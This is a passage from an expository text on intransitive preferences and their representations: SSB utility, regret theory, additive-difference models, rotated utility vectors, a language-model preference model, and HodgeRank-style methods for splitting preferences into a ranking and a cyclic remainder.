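The sum covers every outcome a of p and every outcome b of q, and the person prefers p to q if it is positive. This is *skew-symmetric bilinear* (SSB) utility theory, where "bilinear" means that φ is linear in the probabilities of each lottery separately. Germain Kreweras described the formula in 1961, and Fishburn gave axioms for it in 1982.

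Lotteries give the size of a score a meaning, as they did for ordinary utilities. We can offer the traveller a choice between Cardiff for certain and a lottery over Amsterdam and Bangkok. She likes Amsterdam less than Cardiff and Bangkok more, so some probabilities should make her indifferent. If she is indifferent when Amsterdam's probability is 1/4, then

1/4 × φ(C, A) = 3/4 × φ(B, C),

so her preference for Cardiff over Amsterdam is three times as strong as her preference for Bangkok over Cardiff. Comparisons of this kind fix the ratios between the scores. We can multiply all the scores by the same positive number, but we can't add a constant to them, as we could with a utility function, because φ(x, x) must stay at zero.

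Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, show that preferences have an SSB representation exactly when they satisfy three axioms:

- Continuity: a strict preference between two lotteries survives any small enough change in the probabilities of either.
- Convexity: if she prefers both p and q to r, she prefers every mixture of p and q to r. The same holds if she finds both at least as good as r, both worse, or both no better.
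- Symmetry: suppose q is exactly as good as an even chance of p and r. If some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as an even chance of p and q, the statement stays true when p and r change places throughout.

Symmetry is the least intuitive of the three. It is meant to make the preference for p over q equal in size and opposite in sign to the preference for q over p. Fishburn was not sure whether to regard it as a convention or a testable hypothesis.

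Of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the theory keeps completeness and continuity and drops transitivity and independence. To see how independence fails, suppose the traveller's scores are those in the table above. She prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok. Now consider an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff against an even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff. Four pairs of outcomes are equally likely, and the average score is

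1/4 × [φ(A, B) + φ(A, C) + φ(C, B) + φ(C, C)] = 1/4 × (1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = −1/4.

She therefore prefers the lottery with Bangkok in it. Mixing both options with Cardiff has reversed her preference, because she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam and Bangkok to Cardiff. Gustafsson's money pump for weak independence exploits this kind of reversal, so accepting Fishburn's theory also means rejecting that pump.

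If we add transitivity to the three axioms, we get what Brandl and Brandt call weighted linear utility. Each outcome has a utility and a positive weight, and a person compares lotteries by average utility divided by average weight. If we also add independence, φ(p, q) becomes u(p) − u(q) and the theory reduces to expected utility.

Cycles can arise in SSB theory even when the person ranks the outcomes perfectly consistently. Suppose someone prefers more money to less, and prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give her the larger amount. Her score for any two sums of money is 1 or −1, however far apart they are. She considers three lotteries:

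- £3 for certain;
- £2 with probability 0.6, and otherwise £6;
- £1 with probability 0.4, and otherwise £5.

The certain £3 beats the lottery over £2 and £6 with probability 0.6. That lottery beats the one over £1 and £5 with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, since £6 always wins and £2 wins against £1. The lottery over £1 and £5 beats the certain £3 with probability 0.6. Brandl and Brandt call this the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox and report some experimental support for comparing lotteries this way. The method has the same defect as counting criteria, because a gain of a penny matters as much as a gain of a million pounds.

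### Regret theory

Suppose the traveller's two lotteries depend on the same coin. If it lands heads, she goes to Amsterdam or Bangkok, depending on which lottery she chose. If it lands tails, she goes to Cardiff either way. Comparing Amsterdam with Cardiff now seems odd, because she will never get one when she could have had the other. *Regret theory*, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, compares outcomes only within the same state of the world. Here the average score is half of φ(A, B), so she still chooses Amsterdam.

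According to Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, the usual form of the theory has a function Φ(x, y) for the net advantage of getting x when the alternative would have given y. Like φ, it is skew-symmetric. To compare two options, the person works out Φ in each state and averages using the probabilities of the states. The distinctive assumption is *regret aversion*, which states that for any amounts x > y > z,

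Φ(x, z) > Φ(x, y) + Φ(y, z).

One large missed gain therefore hurts more than two smaller ones that add up to it. If Φ(x, y) is u(x) − u(y), the two sides are equal and the theory reduces to expected utility.

Consider three options f, g and h whose payoffs depend on three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | £0 | £10 | £20 |
| g | £10 | £20 | £0 |
| h | £20 | £0 | £10 |

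Compared with g, f pays £10 less in state 1, £10 less in state 2 and £20 more in state 3. Its average advantage is

1/3 × [Φ(20, 0) − Φ(10, 0) − Φ(20, 10)],

which is positive by regret aversion, so she prefers f to g. The comparisons of g with h and of h with f involve the same three terms in a different order. She therefore prefers g to h and h to f, which completes a cycle. If Φ were the square of the difference, for example, each advantage would be (400 − 100 − 100)/3, or about 67.

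Each option gives her a one-in-three chance of each amount, so an expected utility maximiser would be indifferent between them, as would someone who follows Fishburn's formula for independent lotteries. Fishburn and LaValle (1987), in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, combine the two theories. Each state may lead to a lottery, and the person averages the SSB scores of these lotteries over the states, using her own probabilities. A theory of this kind is close to orthodox expected utility theory. *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (1989) starts from Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility with subjective probabilities, weakens the one that requires an ordering, and adds a dominance principle.

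In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden propose a version of the theory for choices among more than two options. They argue that a regret-averse person who follows it will not go round the cycle forever or lose all her money. This answers the money pump in which a dealer repeats his trades indefinitely, but doesn't by itself answer Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump, in which the traveller makes a single payment to end the offers.

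Regret aversion also predicts the direction of cycles, which makes the theory easier to test. In one set of choices that Humphrey discusses, the outcome depends on the number of a ticket:

| | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| b | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| c | £4 | £4 | £4 |

For someone to choose b over a, c over b and a over c, the average advantage must be positive in all three choices, so their sum must be positive as well. The sum is

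0.3 × [Φ(18, 4) − Φ(18, 8) − Φ(8, 4)] + 0.3 × [Φ(8, 0) − Φ(8, 4) − Φ(4, 0)],

and regret aversion makes both brackets positive. The opposite cycle would require a negative sum, so a regret-averse person can't produce it. When Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden ran the experiment, 12.2 per cent of participants chose in the predicted cycle and 2.2 per cent in the opposite one.

This looks like good evidence for the theory, but there are other explanations. Someone who ranks c above b above a would produce the predicted cycle by making one mistake, but the opposite cycle only by making two, so mistakes could favour the predicted direction if that ranking is common. The display may also have affected people's choices, because the £8 prize appeared in two columns in the choice between a and b but only one in the choice between b and c, and people may give a prize more weight when they see it twice.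 Starmer and Sugden controlled for this and still found more cycles in the predicted direction than in the opposite one (11.1 per cent against 3.3 per cent). Humphrey suspected that their groups of participants differed in their attitude to risk, and ran a new experiment. He found that splitting prizes between columns had some effect but didn't explain all the cycles, and concluded that regret together with the way the choices were displayed fitted the data best.

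A later test by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2014) was less favourable. They measured each participant's regret function and used it to tailor the choices to that person, but still observed only a few intransitive choices. They suggest that models of this kind fail because people don't evaluate each state separately.

### Tversky's additive-difference model

Regret theory compares two options state by state, and we can compare them criterion by criterion in the same way. Tversky proposed this in the paper that reported his gambles. As Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002), in *Nontransitive Decomposable Conjoint Measurement*, present his *additive-difference model*, a person finds x at least as good as y exactly when

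Φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + Φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … + Φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) ≥ 0.

Here uᵢ is the score on criterion i, and the function Φᵢ determines how much a difference on that criterion counts. Each Φᵢ is increasing, and a disadvantage counts as much as an advantage of the same size.

If every Φᵢ multiplies the difference by a fixed weight, the tenant is adding weighted scores. If we allow Φᵢ to be flat in places, which Bouyssou and Pirlot call the weak version of the model, the model includes the other rules that gave her cycles. Under majority rule, every advantage counts as 1. Under the threshold rule for flats D, E and F, a difference in light counts as 0 if it is below 2 points and as, say, 10 otherwise, while a difference in quiet counts at face value.

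Small changes in Φ can even reverse a cycle. Flat A differs from flat B by (+1, +1, −2), and the other two steps have the same differences in another order. If the tenant squares each difference and keeps its sign, the total is 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, so she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. If she takes square roots instead, the total is 1 + 1 − 1.41 = 0.59, so she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The total is zero only when she counts differences in proportion to their size.

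This suggests when the model is transitive. Suppose there are three criteria with the same Φ, and that scores can take any value. For any positive numbers a and b, we can find three options whose successive differences are

(a, b, −a − b), (b, −a − b, a) and (−a − b, a, b),

because every column adds up to zero. Each step of the loop has the total Φ(a) + Φ(b) − Φ(a + b). If this is not zero, the three options form a cycle in one direction or the other. So transitivity requires Φ(a + b) = Φ(a) + Φ(b) for all a and b, and the only increasing functions with this property multiply by a constant. Tversky proved that the same is true when the functions may differ. With three or more criteria and sufficiently fine scores, the model is transitive only if every Φᵢ is linear, which makes it ordinary addition.

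The condition for transitivity is weaker with two criteria, where the model is transitive if and only if Φ₁(d) = Φ₂(td) for some positive number t. For example, if the tenant cubes both differences, d₁³ + d₂³ is positive exactly when d₁ + d₂ is, so she makes the same choices as if she had added the differences without cubing them. This is also why the regret example above has three states. If regret depends only on the difference in utility, two equally likely states have the same Φ and can't produce a cycle.

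In Tversky's model, cycles come only from combining criteria, because the preferences on any single criterion are transitive. Fishburn describes a more general version in which each criterion has its own pairwise score, so a person could have cyclic preferences even among flats that differ only in location.

### Turning vectors by 90 degrees

We can also calculate pairwise scores from utility vectors. Let v(x) be a vector with two entries, and let R be the operation that turns a vector clockwise by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (b, −a). We define

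φ(x, y) = v(x)ᵀ R v(y),

which means that we turn y's vector, multiply it entry by entry with x's vector, and add the results. If v(x) = (x₁, x₂) and v(y) = (y₁, y₂), this gives

φ(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁.

Swapping x and y changes the sign of the score, as required. The score is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from x anticlockwise to y. So the person prefers x to y if y lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from x.

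Now place the traveller's cities on a circle of radius 1, each 120 degrees from the next:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

Then

φ(A, B) = 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87

φ(B, C) = (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87

φ(C, A) = (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87.

The exact value is the sine of 120 degrees, or √3/2. Each city beats the next by the same amount, and two numbers per city are enough to represent the whole cycle.

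Ordinary utility fits the same formula. If v(x) = (u(x), 1), then φ(x, y) = u(x) × 1 − 1 × u(y), the difference in utility. These vectors all end on a horizontal line above the origin, so they lie within half a turn of each other and can be ranked by angle. Replacing the 1 with a positive weight gives weighted linear utility, where φ(x, y) is positive exactly when the first entry divided by the weight is larger for x than for y. In two dimensions, a cycle requires vectors on all sides of the origin.

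That limits what two dimensions can represent. Suppose the traveller can also stay at home, which she likes less than any of the three cities. Home would have to lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from each city, so all three cities would lie within one half of the circle and could not form a cycle. Four dimensions can represent these preferences. We apply the rotation separately to the first two entries and the last two, and add the results. The first pair holds each city's vector from the cycle, with (0, 0) for home. The second pair is (u, 1), with the same u for every city and a lower u for home.

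More generally, enough dimensions can reproduce any skew-symmetric table. To see how, pick two options x and y whose score s = φ(x, y) is not zero, and give every option z the vector

(φ(z, y)/s, φ(x, z)).

This makes x's vector (1, 0) and y's vector (0, s). With these vectors, the formula gives the correct score for every pair that includes x or y. We then subtract the formula's scores for all pairs from the table. The resulting table has only zeros for x and y, so we can ignore them and repeat the process for the other options with two new dimensions. Each round deals with at least two options, and a single remaining option needs no further dimensions. A table for n options therefore needs at most n dimensions if n is even and n − 1 if n is odd.

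Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, prove a version of this theorem that gives each of k options a vector with 2k dimensions. Three options would get six dimensions, although two are enough. Their other version, for an even number of options, uses as many dimensions as there are options. A table with a simple structure may need far fewer dimensions than either version uses; for example, a utility function over a thousand options needs only two.

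### Learning vectors for language-model answers

Zhang and colleagues use these vectors to predict which of two answers from a language model people will prefer. Developers often train a *reward model* for this purpose, which gives each answer x to a prompt a single number r(x). In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers x to y is

1/(1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

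This probability is above 1/2 exactly when x has the higher reward, so the predictions cannot form a cycle. A model that takes both answers as input can predict cycles, but it has to process every pair, and its prediction may depend on which answer comes first.

The *General Preference Model* takes one answer at a time, as a reward model does, but produces a vector instead of a number. It then calculates φ(x, y) with the rotation formula and uses it in place of r(x) − r(y). It also learns how much weight to give each pair of dimensions for a given prompt. To compare a hundred answers, it has to produce only a hundred vectors, and the comparisons are simple arithmetic.

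Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on four data sets of cyclic preferences, which they had built from ratings of answers by criteria such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. It predicted 100 per cent of the preferences in each, while the reward model scored 62.4, 61.6, 50.0 and 62.9 per cent. Zhang and colleagues compare the reward model's results to random guessing, but only the 50.0 is at that level. A ranking can agree with two of the three preferences in a cycle, so if the three are equally common, a model that gives each answer a single number can predict at most 66.7 per cent of them. Three of the four results are close to that limit. The training and test pairs were different but came from the same data sets. The test shows that the General Preference Model can learn a cycle when there is one, but because the cycles were built in, it doesn't show how often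 people's preferences between answers are cyclic.

On ordinary data the advantage was smaller. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models:

| Numbers per answer | Average accuracy, 2-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reward model) | 74.85% | 90.56% |
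| 2 | 80.33% | 91.37% |
| 4 | 80.43% | 91.60% |
| 6 | 82.29% | 91.86% |
| 8 | 81.00% | 91.90% |

Most of the improvement for the smaller model came from questions about general conversation, and on safety questions it did slightly worse than the reward model. These gains are hard to attribute to cycles, because each RewardBench question has a prompt with one better and one worse answer, and a model that gives each answer a single number could in principle get every question right. The vectors may be easier to learn from the training data.

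Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of model to train an 8-billion-parameter language model. After three rounds of their own training method, with the smaller preference models as judges, its answers beat GPT-4-turbo's 48.25 per cent of the time with vectors and 44.20 per cent with rewards. But the vectors also led to longer answers, which judges tend to favour. After a correction for length, the figures were 37.74 per cent with vectors and 42.21 per cent with rewards.

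### Groups of utility functions

Fishburn's theory gives up both independence and transitivity. In *Coalitional Expected Multi‐Utility Theory*, Hara, Ok and Riella (2019) keep independence and study what happens when any of the other axioms is dropped. They prove that if a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy independence, and she finds each lottery at least as good as itself, then a collection of groups of utility functions represents her preferences. She finds p at least as good as q exactly when there is a group in which every function gives p at least as high an expected utility as q.

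The tenant who counts criteria is an example. Her utility functions are the scores for light, quiet and location, and her groups are the three possible pairs. She finds one flat at least as good as another when it scores at least as high on both criteria in some pair, which is majority rule. If she compares draws by their expected scores, her preferences also satisfy independence, for the same reason the lexicographic tenant's did.

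There is an equivalent way to state the theorem, though it may need different groups. She finds p at least as good as q exactly when no group blocks it, so that every group contains at least one function that ranks p at least as high. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), an earlier version of the same paper, use this form to show what each further axiom adds. The table applies their results to the three flats:

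| Axioms besides independence | Requirement on the groups | Example | Preferences between the flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, continuity | Any two groups share a function | Light and quiet; quiet and location; light and location | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Completeness, continuity, no cycles | All the groups share a function | Light and quiet; light and location | A over B, B over C, indifferent between A and C |
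| Completeness, continuity, transitive strict preference | There is one group | Light, quiet and location | Indifferent between all three |
| Transitivity, continuity | Each group has one function | Light; quiet; location | All three incomparable |
| Completeness, transitivity, continuity | There is one group with one function | The total of the three scores | Indifferent between all three |

Completeness requires the groups to overlap. If she does not find p at least as good as q, then every function in some group ranks q strictly higher. Every other group shares a function with this one, so every group contains a function that ranks q higher, and she finds q at least as good as p.

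If one function belongs to every group, her strict preferences can't form a cycle. She strictly prefers p to q only when every function in some group gives p a higher value than q, and that group includes the shared function. The shared function's value therefore rises with every strict preference and can't return to where it began. In the table's example the shared function is light, so she never strictly prefers a darker flat.

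With a single group of utility functions, one option is strictly preferred to another only if every function gives it a higher value, so strict preference is transitive, but indifference need not be. Hara and colleagues describe someone with two utility functions for amounts between 0 and 1, t and t². She compares 0.5 for certain, 0.6 for certain and a coin toss between 0 and 1. By t², the coin toss is worth 0.5, which is more than either certain amount, but by t it is worth no more than either, so she is indifferent between the coin toss and each of them. But she prefers 0.6 to 0.5. The coffee drinker had the same pattern because she couldn't taste small differences, while this person can tell the options apart but has two views about risk.

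Continuity alone ensures only that we can choose *compact* groups, which roughly means that they are bounded and include their own limits. It doesn't require the groups to overlap. Transitivity alone is harder to describe, and Hara and colleagues leave the form of its groups as an open problem.

The distinction between ruling out cycles and requiring transitive strict preference matters for the well-known experimental finding of *preference reversal*. Many people choose a bet with a high chance of a modest prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but demand a higher price to sell the second. This is impossible if strict preference is transitive, because any sum they strictly prefer to the chosen bet must also be better than the other bet, so their minimum price for the other bet can't be higher. Hara and colleagues construct preferences that are complete, continuous and free of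 cycles, and that satisfy independence, but still show the reversal. So the finding is evidence against transitivity under these assumptions, but not evidence of cycles.

If the traveller's preferences among Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff form a cycle and satisfy independence, then for every lottery over the three cities there is another that she prefers. Any such lottery gives at least one city a positive probability, and she prefers another city to that one. By independence, she prefers the lottery that replaces that city with the one she prefers. In Fishburn's theory, by contrast, there is always a lottery to which she prefers no other. This is possible only because he lets independence fail whenever the preferences are cyclic.

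## Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cyclic remainder

Someone who notices a cycle in her preferences, or anyone advising her, may still want a ranking. If we know how strongly she prefers each option to every other, we can look for the utility function whose differences come closest to these strengths of preference. The *cyclic remainder* is the part of them that this function leaves unexplained.

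### The best-fitting utility function

Suppose a traveller's scores are 3 for Amsterdam over Bangkok, 2 for Bangkok over Cardiff and 1 for Cardiff over Amsterdam. To find the utility of a city, we average its scores against all three cities, counting 0 for its score against itself:

u(A) = (0 + 3 − 1)/3 = 2/3

u(B) = (−3 + 0 + 2)/3 = −1/3

u(C) = (1 − 2 + 0)/3 = −1/3.

Amsterdam comes first, and Bangkok and Cardiff tie. Subtracting the differences in utility from the scores gives the remainder:

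| Pair | Score | Difference in utility | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The remainder is a pure cycle, in which each city beats the next by 2. If we average the remainders in the same way as the scores, every city gets 0, so there is no ranking left.

These utilities are the *least-squares* fit: no other utility function leaves a smaller sum of squared remainders. Raising u(A) slightly lowers all of A's remainders against the other cities by the same amount, which reduces the sum of squares if those remainders have a positive total. If the total is negative, lowering u(A) slightly reduces the sum instead. At the best fit, each city's remainders must therefore add up to zero. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the remainders, so we can also make the utilities add up to zero, and then the only solution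 is the average.

The sum of the squares of the original scores equals the sum of the squares of the two parts. Here the scores give 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, the differences in utility give 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and the remainders give 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. The ranking therefore accounts for only a seventh of the total, so we shouldn't put much trust in it.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) developed this method, now known as HodgeRank, for data in which many comparisons are missing, in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. Their data include film ratings from Netflix, where 99 per cent of the possible ratings are missing. A film that only harsh critics have rated will have a low average rating, so Jiang and colleagues compare two films using only the viewers who rated both. They draw a graph with a dot for each film and a line between any two films that can be compared this way.

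We can split the scores on any such graph in exactly one way into differences in utility and a part in which each option's wins and losses balance, by a theorem called the *Hodge decomposition*. If the lines connect all the options, the utility function is unique except for an added constant. When comparisons are missing, a simple average no longer works, because the options have faced different opponents. But each option's remainders must still add up to zero, which gives one linear equation per option, and a computer can solve these equations quickly. Jiang and colleagues also give more weight to pairs with more comparisons. They describe the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

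### Remainders without cycles

A cycle of preferences always leaves a remainder, because the scores around it are all positive but the differences in utility add up to zero. A ranking can leave a remainder too. Suppose the scores are 3 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 3 for A over C. These preferences form a ranking, and the averages give utilities of 2, 0 and −2. The utilities predict scores of 2, 2 and 4, which leaves a remainder of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for C over A. The remainder arises because the strengths of the preferences are inconsistent, since A over C would have to score 6, the sum of the other two scores, for the utilities to fit exactly.

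Singh and Davidov work out in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* how large the remainder must be to produce a cycle. Suppose the utility of A is higher than that of B by a, and the utility of B is higher than that of C by a. Suppose also that the remainder is b for A over B, B over C and C over A. The scores for A over B and for B over C are then a + b, and the score for A over C is 2a − b. The preferences form a cycle only if b is more than twice a. In the example, a is 2 and b is 1, so the preferences don't form a cycle.

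Removing the remainder can even reverse a preference that was never part of a cycle. Suppose someone scores A over B at 1, A over C at 1 and B over C at 10. She ranks the options A, B, C, but the averages are 2/3 for A, 3 for B and −11/3 for C, so the best-fitting utility function puts B first. The reason is that the method also compares A and B indirectly. With n options,

u(A) − u(B) = 2/n × φ(A, B) + 1/n × Σ [φ(A, z) + φ(z, B)],

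where the sum covers every other option z. Her direct score for A over B is 1, but the route through C gives 1 − 10 = −9, and 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−9) = −7/3. With a hundred options, the direct comparison has a weight of only 2 per cent. This is an advantage if each score is a noisy measurement of a difference in utility, since the indirect routes then supply extra evidence. If she is sure that she prefers A to B, it is hard to see why her opinion of C should overrule her.

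Under this formula, the ranking also depends on which other options are available. In the 3, 2, 1 example, suppose the travel agent offers three identical trips to Cardiff instead of one. Amsterdam now beats Bangkok by 3 and loses to each Cardiff trip by 1, so its utility is 0. Bangkok's is (−3 + 2 + 2 + 2)/5 = 3/5, which puts it first. Someone therefore has to decide which options count as distinct, just as the tenant had to decide whether quiet by day and quiet by night were two criteria.

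### When some comparisons are missing

If every pair has a score, there is no cyclic remainder exactly when φ(x, y) + φ(y, z) + φ(z, x) is zero for every three options. Jiang and colleagues call this sum the *curl* of the triangle and point out that the same condition applies to currency trading. Suppose one euro buys 1.10 dollars, one dollar buys 0.80 pounds and one pound buys 1.20 euros. A trader who goes around the triangle ends up with 1.10 × 0.80 × 1.20 = 1.056 euros for each euro she started with. The logarithms of the exchange rates act as pairwise scores, and their sum around the triangle is zero only if there is no such profit. If the sum is zero for every triangle, all the rates follow from a single price for each currency.

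Checking triangles can miss a cycle if some pairs have no score. Suppose the traveller prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok, Bangkok to Cardiff, Cardiff to Dublin, and Dublin to Amsterdam, each with a score of 1, but has never compared Amsterdam with Cardiff or Bangkok with Dublin. Her preferences form a cycle, but there are no complete triangles to check. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of remainder *harmonic*. If she did compare Amsterdam with Cardiff and gave Amsterdam a score of s, the triangle A, B, C would have a curl of 2 − s and the triangle A, C, D a curl of 2 + s. These add up to 4, so at least one triangle would be inconsistent for any value of s.

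Jiang and colleagues suggest that if most of the remainder consists of triangles, a ranking may be wrong in its details but right in broad outline. In their example, gourmets disagree about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the luxuries to the fast food. The suggestion fits this example but isn't a safe general rule, because when every pair has a score, the whole remainder consists of triangles, including any cycle that links the top of the ranking to the bottom. It is better to check, for each pair, whether the remainder is larger than the difference in utility.

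### Preferences as slopes

When options vary continuously, we can represent preferences with arrows instead of scores. Suppose flats can have any amount of light, x, and quiet, y. At each point (x, y) we draw an arrow in the direction of the small change the tenant would most like, and make it longer for a stronger wish. niplav (2022) lists such *vector fields* among the possible representations of inconsistent preferences and mentions closely related work by Aird and Shovelain from 2020.

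If the tenant has a utility function, we can picture it as the height of a landscape. Her arrows point straight uphill and are longer where the slope is steeper. For example, if her utility is xy, the arrow at (x, y) is (y, x), so in a quiet, dark flat she mainly wants more light.

Now let x and y be the differences from an average flat, and suppose the arrows are (−y, x). On any circle around the average flat, the arrows all point anticlockwise around it. The tenant could go all the way around by small changes, each of which she likes, and end up in the flat she started with. These arrows can't be the uphill directions of any landscape, because a path that always goes uphill can't return to its start.

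The curl measures this rotation. If the arrow at (x, y) is (P, Q), the curl is the rate at which Q changes with x, minus the rate at which P changes with y. For the arrows (y, x) it is 1 − 1 = 0, and for (−y, x) it is 1 − (−1) = 2. A nonzero curl means that the arrows don't match the slope of any utility function. As with triangles, it doesn't always mean there is a cycle. The arrows (1, x) have a curl of 1, but every small change the tenant likes increases x × e^y, so a series of such changes can't bring her back to where she started.

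To split the arrows into two parts, we find the utility function whose slopes are closest to them, again measured by the sum of squares. Suppose the arrows are (−x − y, x − y), which spiral in towards the average flat. Over a circular region around that flat, the best-fitting utility function is −(x² + y²)/2, with its peak at the centre. Subtracting its slopes from the arrows leaves the pure rotation (−y, x).

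Zero curl guarantees a utility function only if the space of options has no holes. Suppose a camper choosing where to pitch her tent on the land around a lake would always like to be a little further anticlockwise. If we measure x and y from the middle of the lake, her arrows could be (−y, x)/(x² + y²), which have zero curl everywhere on land. On any stretch of shore that doesn't go all the way around, the angle she has walked through is a utility function. But after a full circle the angle has grown by 360 degrees and she is back where she began. Without the lake, we could shrink her loop to a point and would find some curl on the way. The lake has the same effect as the two comparisons that the traveller with four cities never made.

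niplav considers the repair of preferences over lotteries an unsolved problem. In Fishburn's theory, however, the split for outcomes carries over to lotteries. If φ(a, b) = u(a) − u(b) + r(a, b) for every two outcomes, then averaging over the draws from p and q gives

φ(p, q) = expected u of p − expected u of q + r(p, q),

where r(p, q) is the average remainder. The first two terms are ordinary expected utility, and r accounts for every departure from it.

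### Reversing as few preferences as possible

Another way to get a ranking is to change as few of the person's preferences as possible. If we only count how many change, the 3, 2, 1 example has three equally good solutions, because reversing any one preference breaks the cycle. If we also count their strength, we reverse the weakest one, the preference for Cardiff over Amsterdam, which has a score of only 1. The ranking is then Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff. Amsterdam comes first, as it did with the averages, but the traveller keeps her preference for Bangkok over Cardiff. This method puts all the inconsistency on one link instead of spreading it over all three, as the least-squares method did.

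The difference is clearer with four options. Suppose someone prefers A to B and C, B to C and D, C to D, and D to A. Every cycle in her preferences includes the preference for D over A, so reversing it gives the ranking A, B, C, D. No other single reversal gives a ranking. If all her scores are 1, averaging ties A with B at 1/4 and C with D at −1/4. Counting reversals also leaves preferences unchanged if they already form a ranking, so the person with scores of 1, 1 and 10 keeps A in first place.

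niplav proposes a version that also fills gaps in the preferences. The method treats each preference as an arrow between two options and counts how many arrows we must add or delete to turn the person's preferences into a complete ranking without ties. It tries every possible ranking and keeps those that need the fewest changes.

Often many rankings tie for the fewest changes. If someone has three options, A, B and C, and their only preference is A over B, three rankings tie because C can go anywhere. niplav's larger example has seven options and these preferences: a over b, b over c, c over d, c over e, e over f, f over g, and g over b. Of the 5,040 possible rankings, 49 tie. Each keeps six of the seven preferences and drops one of the five that form the cycle b, c, e, f, g. Depending on which one is dropped, between 4 and 29 rankings fit the remaining six.

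niplav calls the number of tied rankings the *confusion* of the preferences. A complete ranking has a confusion of 1, and someone with no preferences among n options has the maximum, n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The measure doesn't distinguish gaps from contradictions, though. The person who only prefers A to B has a confusion of 3, and so does the traveller with a cycle of three cities, who has no gaps at all. niplav also checked every possible pattern of arrows for small numbers of options and was surprised to find that the average confusion rises with the number of options, from about 2.6 for three options to 4.9 for four. Only 28 per cent of the patterns with three options and 16 per cent of those with four had a single best ranking. These figures treat all patterns as equally common, and real preferences are probably more orderly than that.

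Trying every ranking also takes too long. Ten options have about 3.6 million rankings, and twenty have more than 2 × 10^18. Cleverer methods can skip many of these, but finding the ranking with the fewest reversals is *NP-hard*, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Jiang and colleagues give ease of computation as one of their main reasons for preferring least squares.

As a compromise, they also discuss minimising the sum of the absolute remainders instead of their squares. Suppose someone is indifferent between four films but mistakenly reports a score of 1 for A over B. Least squares gives A a utility of 1/4 and B −1/4, so the mistake affects the ranking. Minimising the absolute remainders gives all four films the same utility and leaves the whole score of 1 as a remainder. This is still easy to compute, but it doesn't always give a single answer. In the 3, 2, 1 example,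 the three remainders add up to 6 for every utility function, so all utility functions that leave none of them negative are equally good.

### What a repair may remove

If a cycle came from mistakes, discarding it would lose nothing. But Jiang and colleagues stress that cycles may be inherent in the data, and that someone who judges by several criteria can have one without making any error.

A repair can also go wrong for the traveller who enjoys the round trip itself. If she gives each leg a score of 1, all three utilities are 0, and the remainder contains everything she cares about. A travel agent who relied on the utility function might book her a month in Cardiff when she wanted to keep travelling. Her real options were journeys, so it makes sense to check how the options are described before repairing the preferences.

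This doesn't help the tenant who counts criteria, since she wants one flat and doesn't enjoy moving. Any ranking of her flats will go against at least one preference she can explain. She may accept that if she regards counting criteria as a rough method that misled her, but if she endorses the method, the ranking no longer describes what she wants.

The method counts adding a preference and removing one as equal changes, but niplav asks whether adding one changes a person more. For the woman with two job offers, removing a preference seems worse, because it might overrule something she was sure about, while adding one settles something she had left open. The method also requires a ranking without ties, so someone who is indifferent between two tins of soup will end up with a preference for one.

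Splitting the scores into two parts is safer in this respect than reversing preferences, because we can keep the remainder and add it back to recover the original scores. Information is lost only when someone acts on the utility function alone. With scores of 3, 3 and 3, the utility function agrees with every preference, so acting on it alone preserves the order. With 3, 2 and 1, acting on it alone means giving the traveller Amsterdam when she would rather have Cardiff.

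### Estimating the remainder from data

We have to estimate the scores, and random errors will leave a remainder even if the true preferences have none. Singh and Davidov therefore treat each observed score as a true score plus an error, and the true score as a difference in utility plus a cyclic part. With 20 options there are 190 pairs. The utilities have 19 degrees of freedom and the cyclic part has the other 171, so if every pair has the same amount of error, nine tenths of it ends up in the remainder.

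To separate real cycles from errors, they look for a cyclic part built from as few triangles as possible. They first mark the pairs whose remainders differ significantly from zero. Then they add triangles to the model in stages, starting with those in which all three pairs are marked, and stop when the model fits the data. In one simulation, with 20 options, 30 comparisons of each pair and a cyclic part of two triangles, the method got the direction of 0.74 pairs wrong on average, compared with 3.76 for a model with only a ranking and 8.08 when every pair was estimated separately. The method assumes that the true cyclic part is simple. The simulated data fit this assumption, so the advantage may be smaller on other data.

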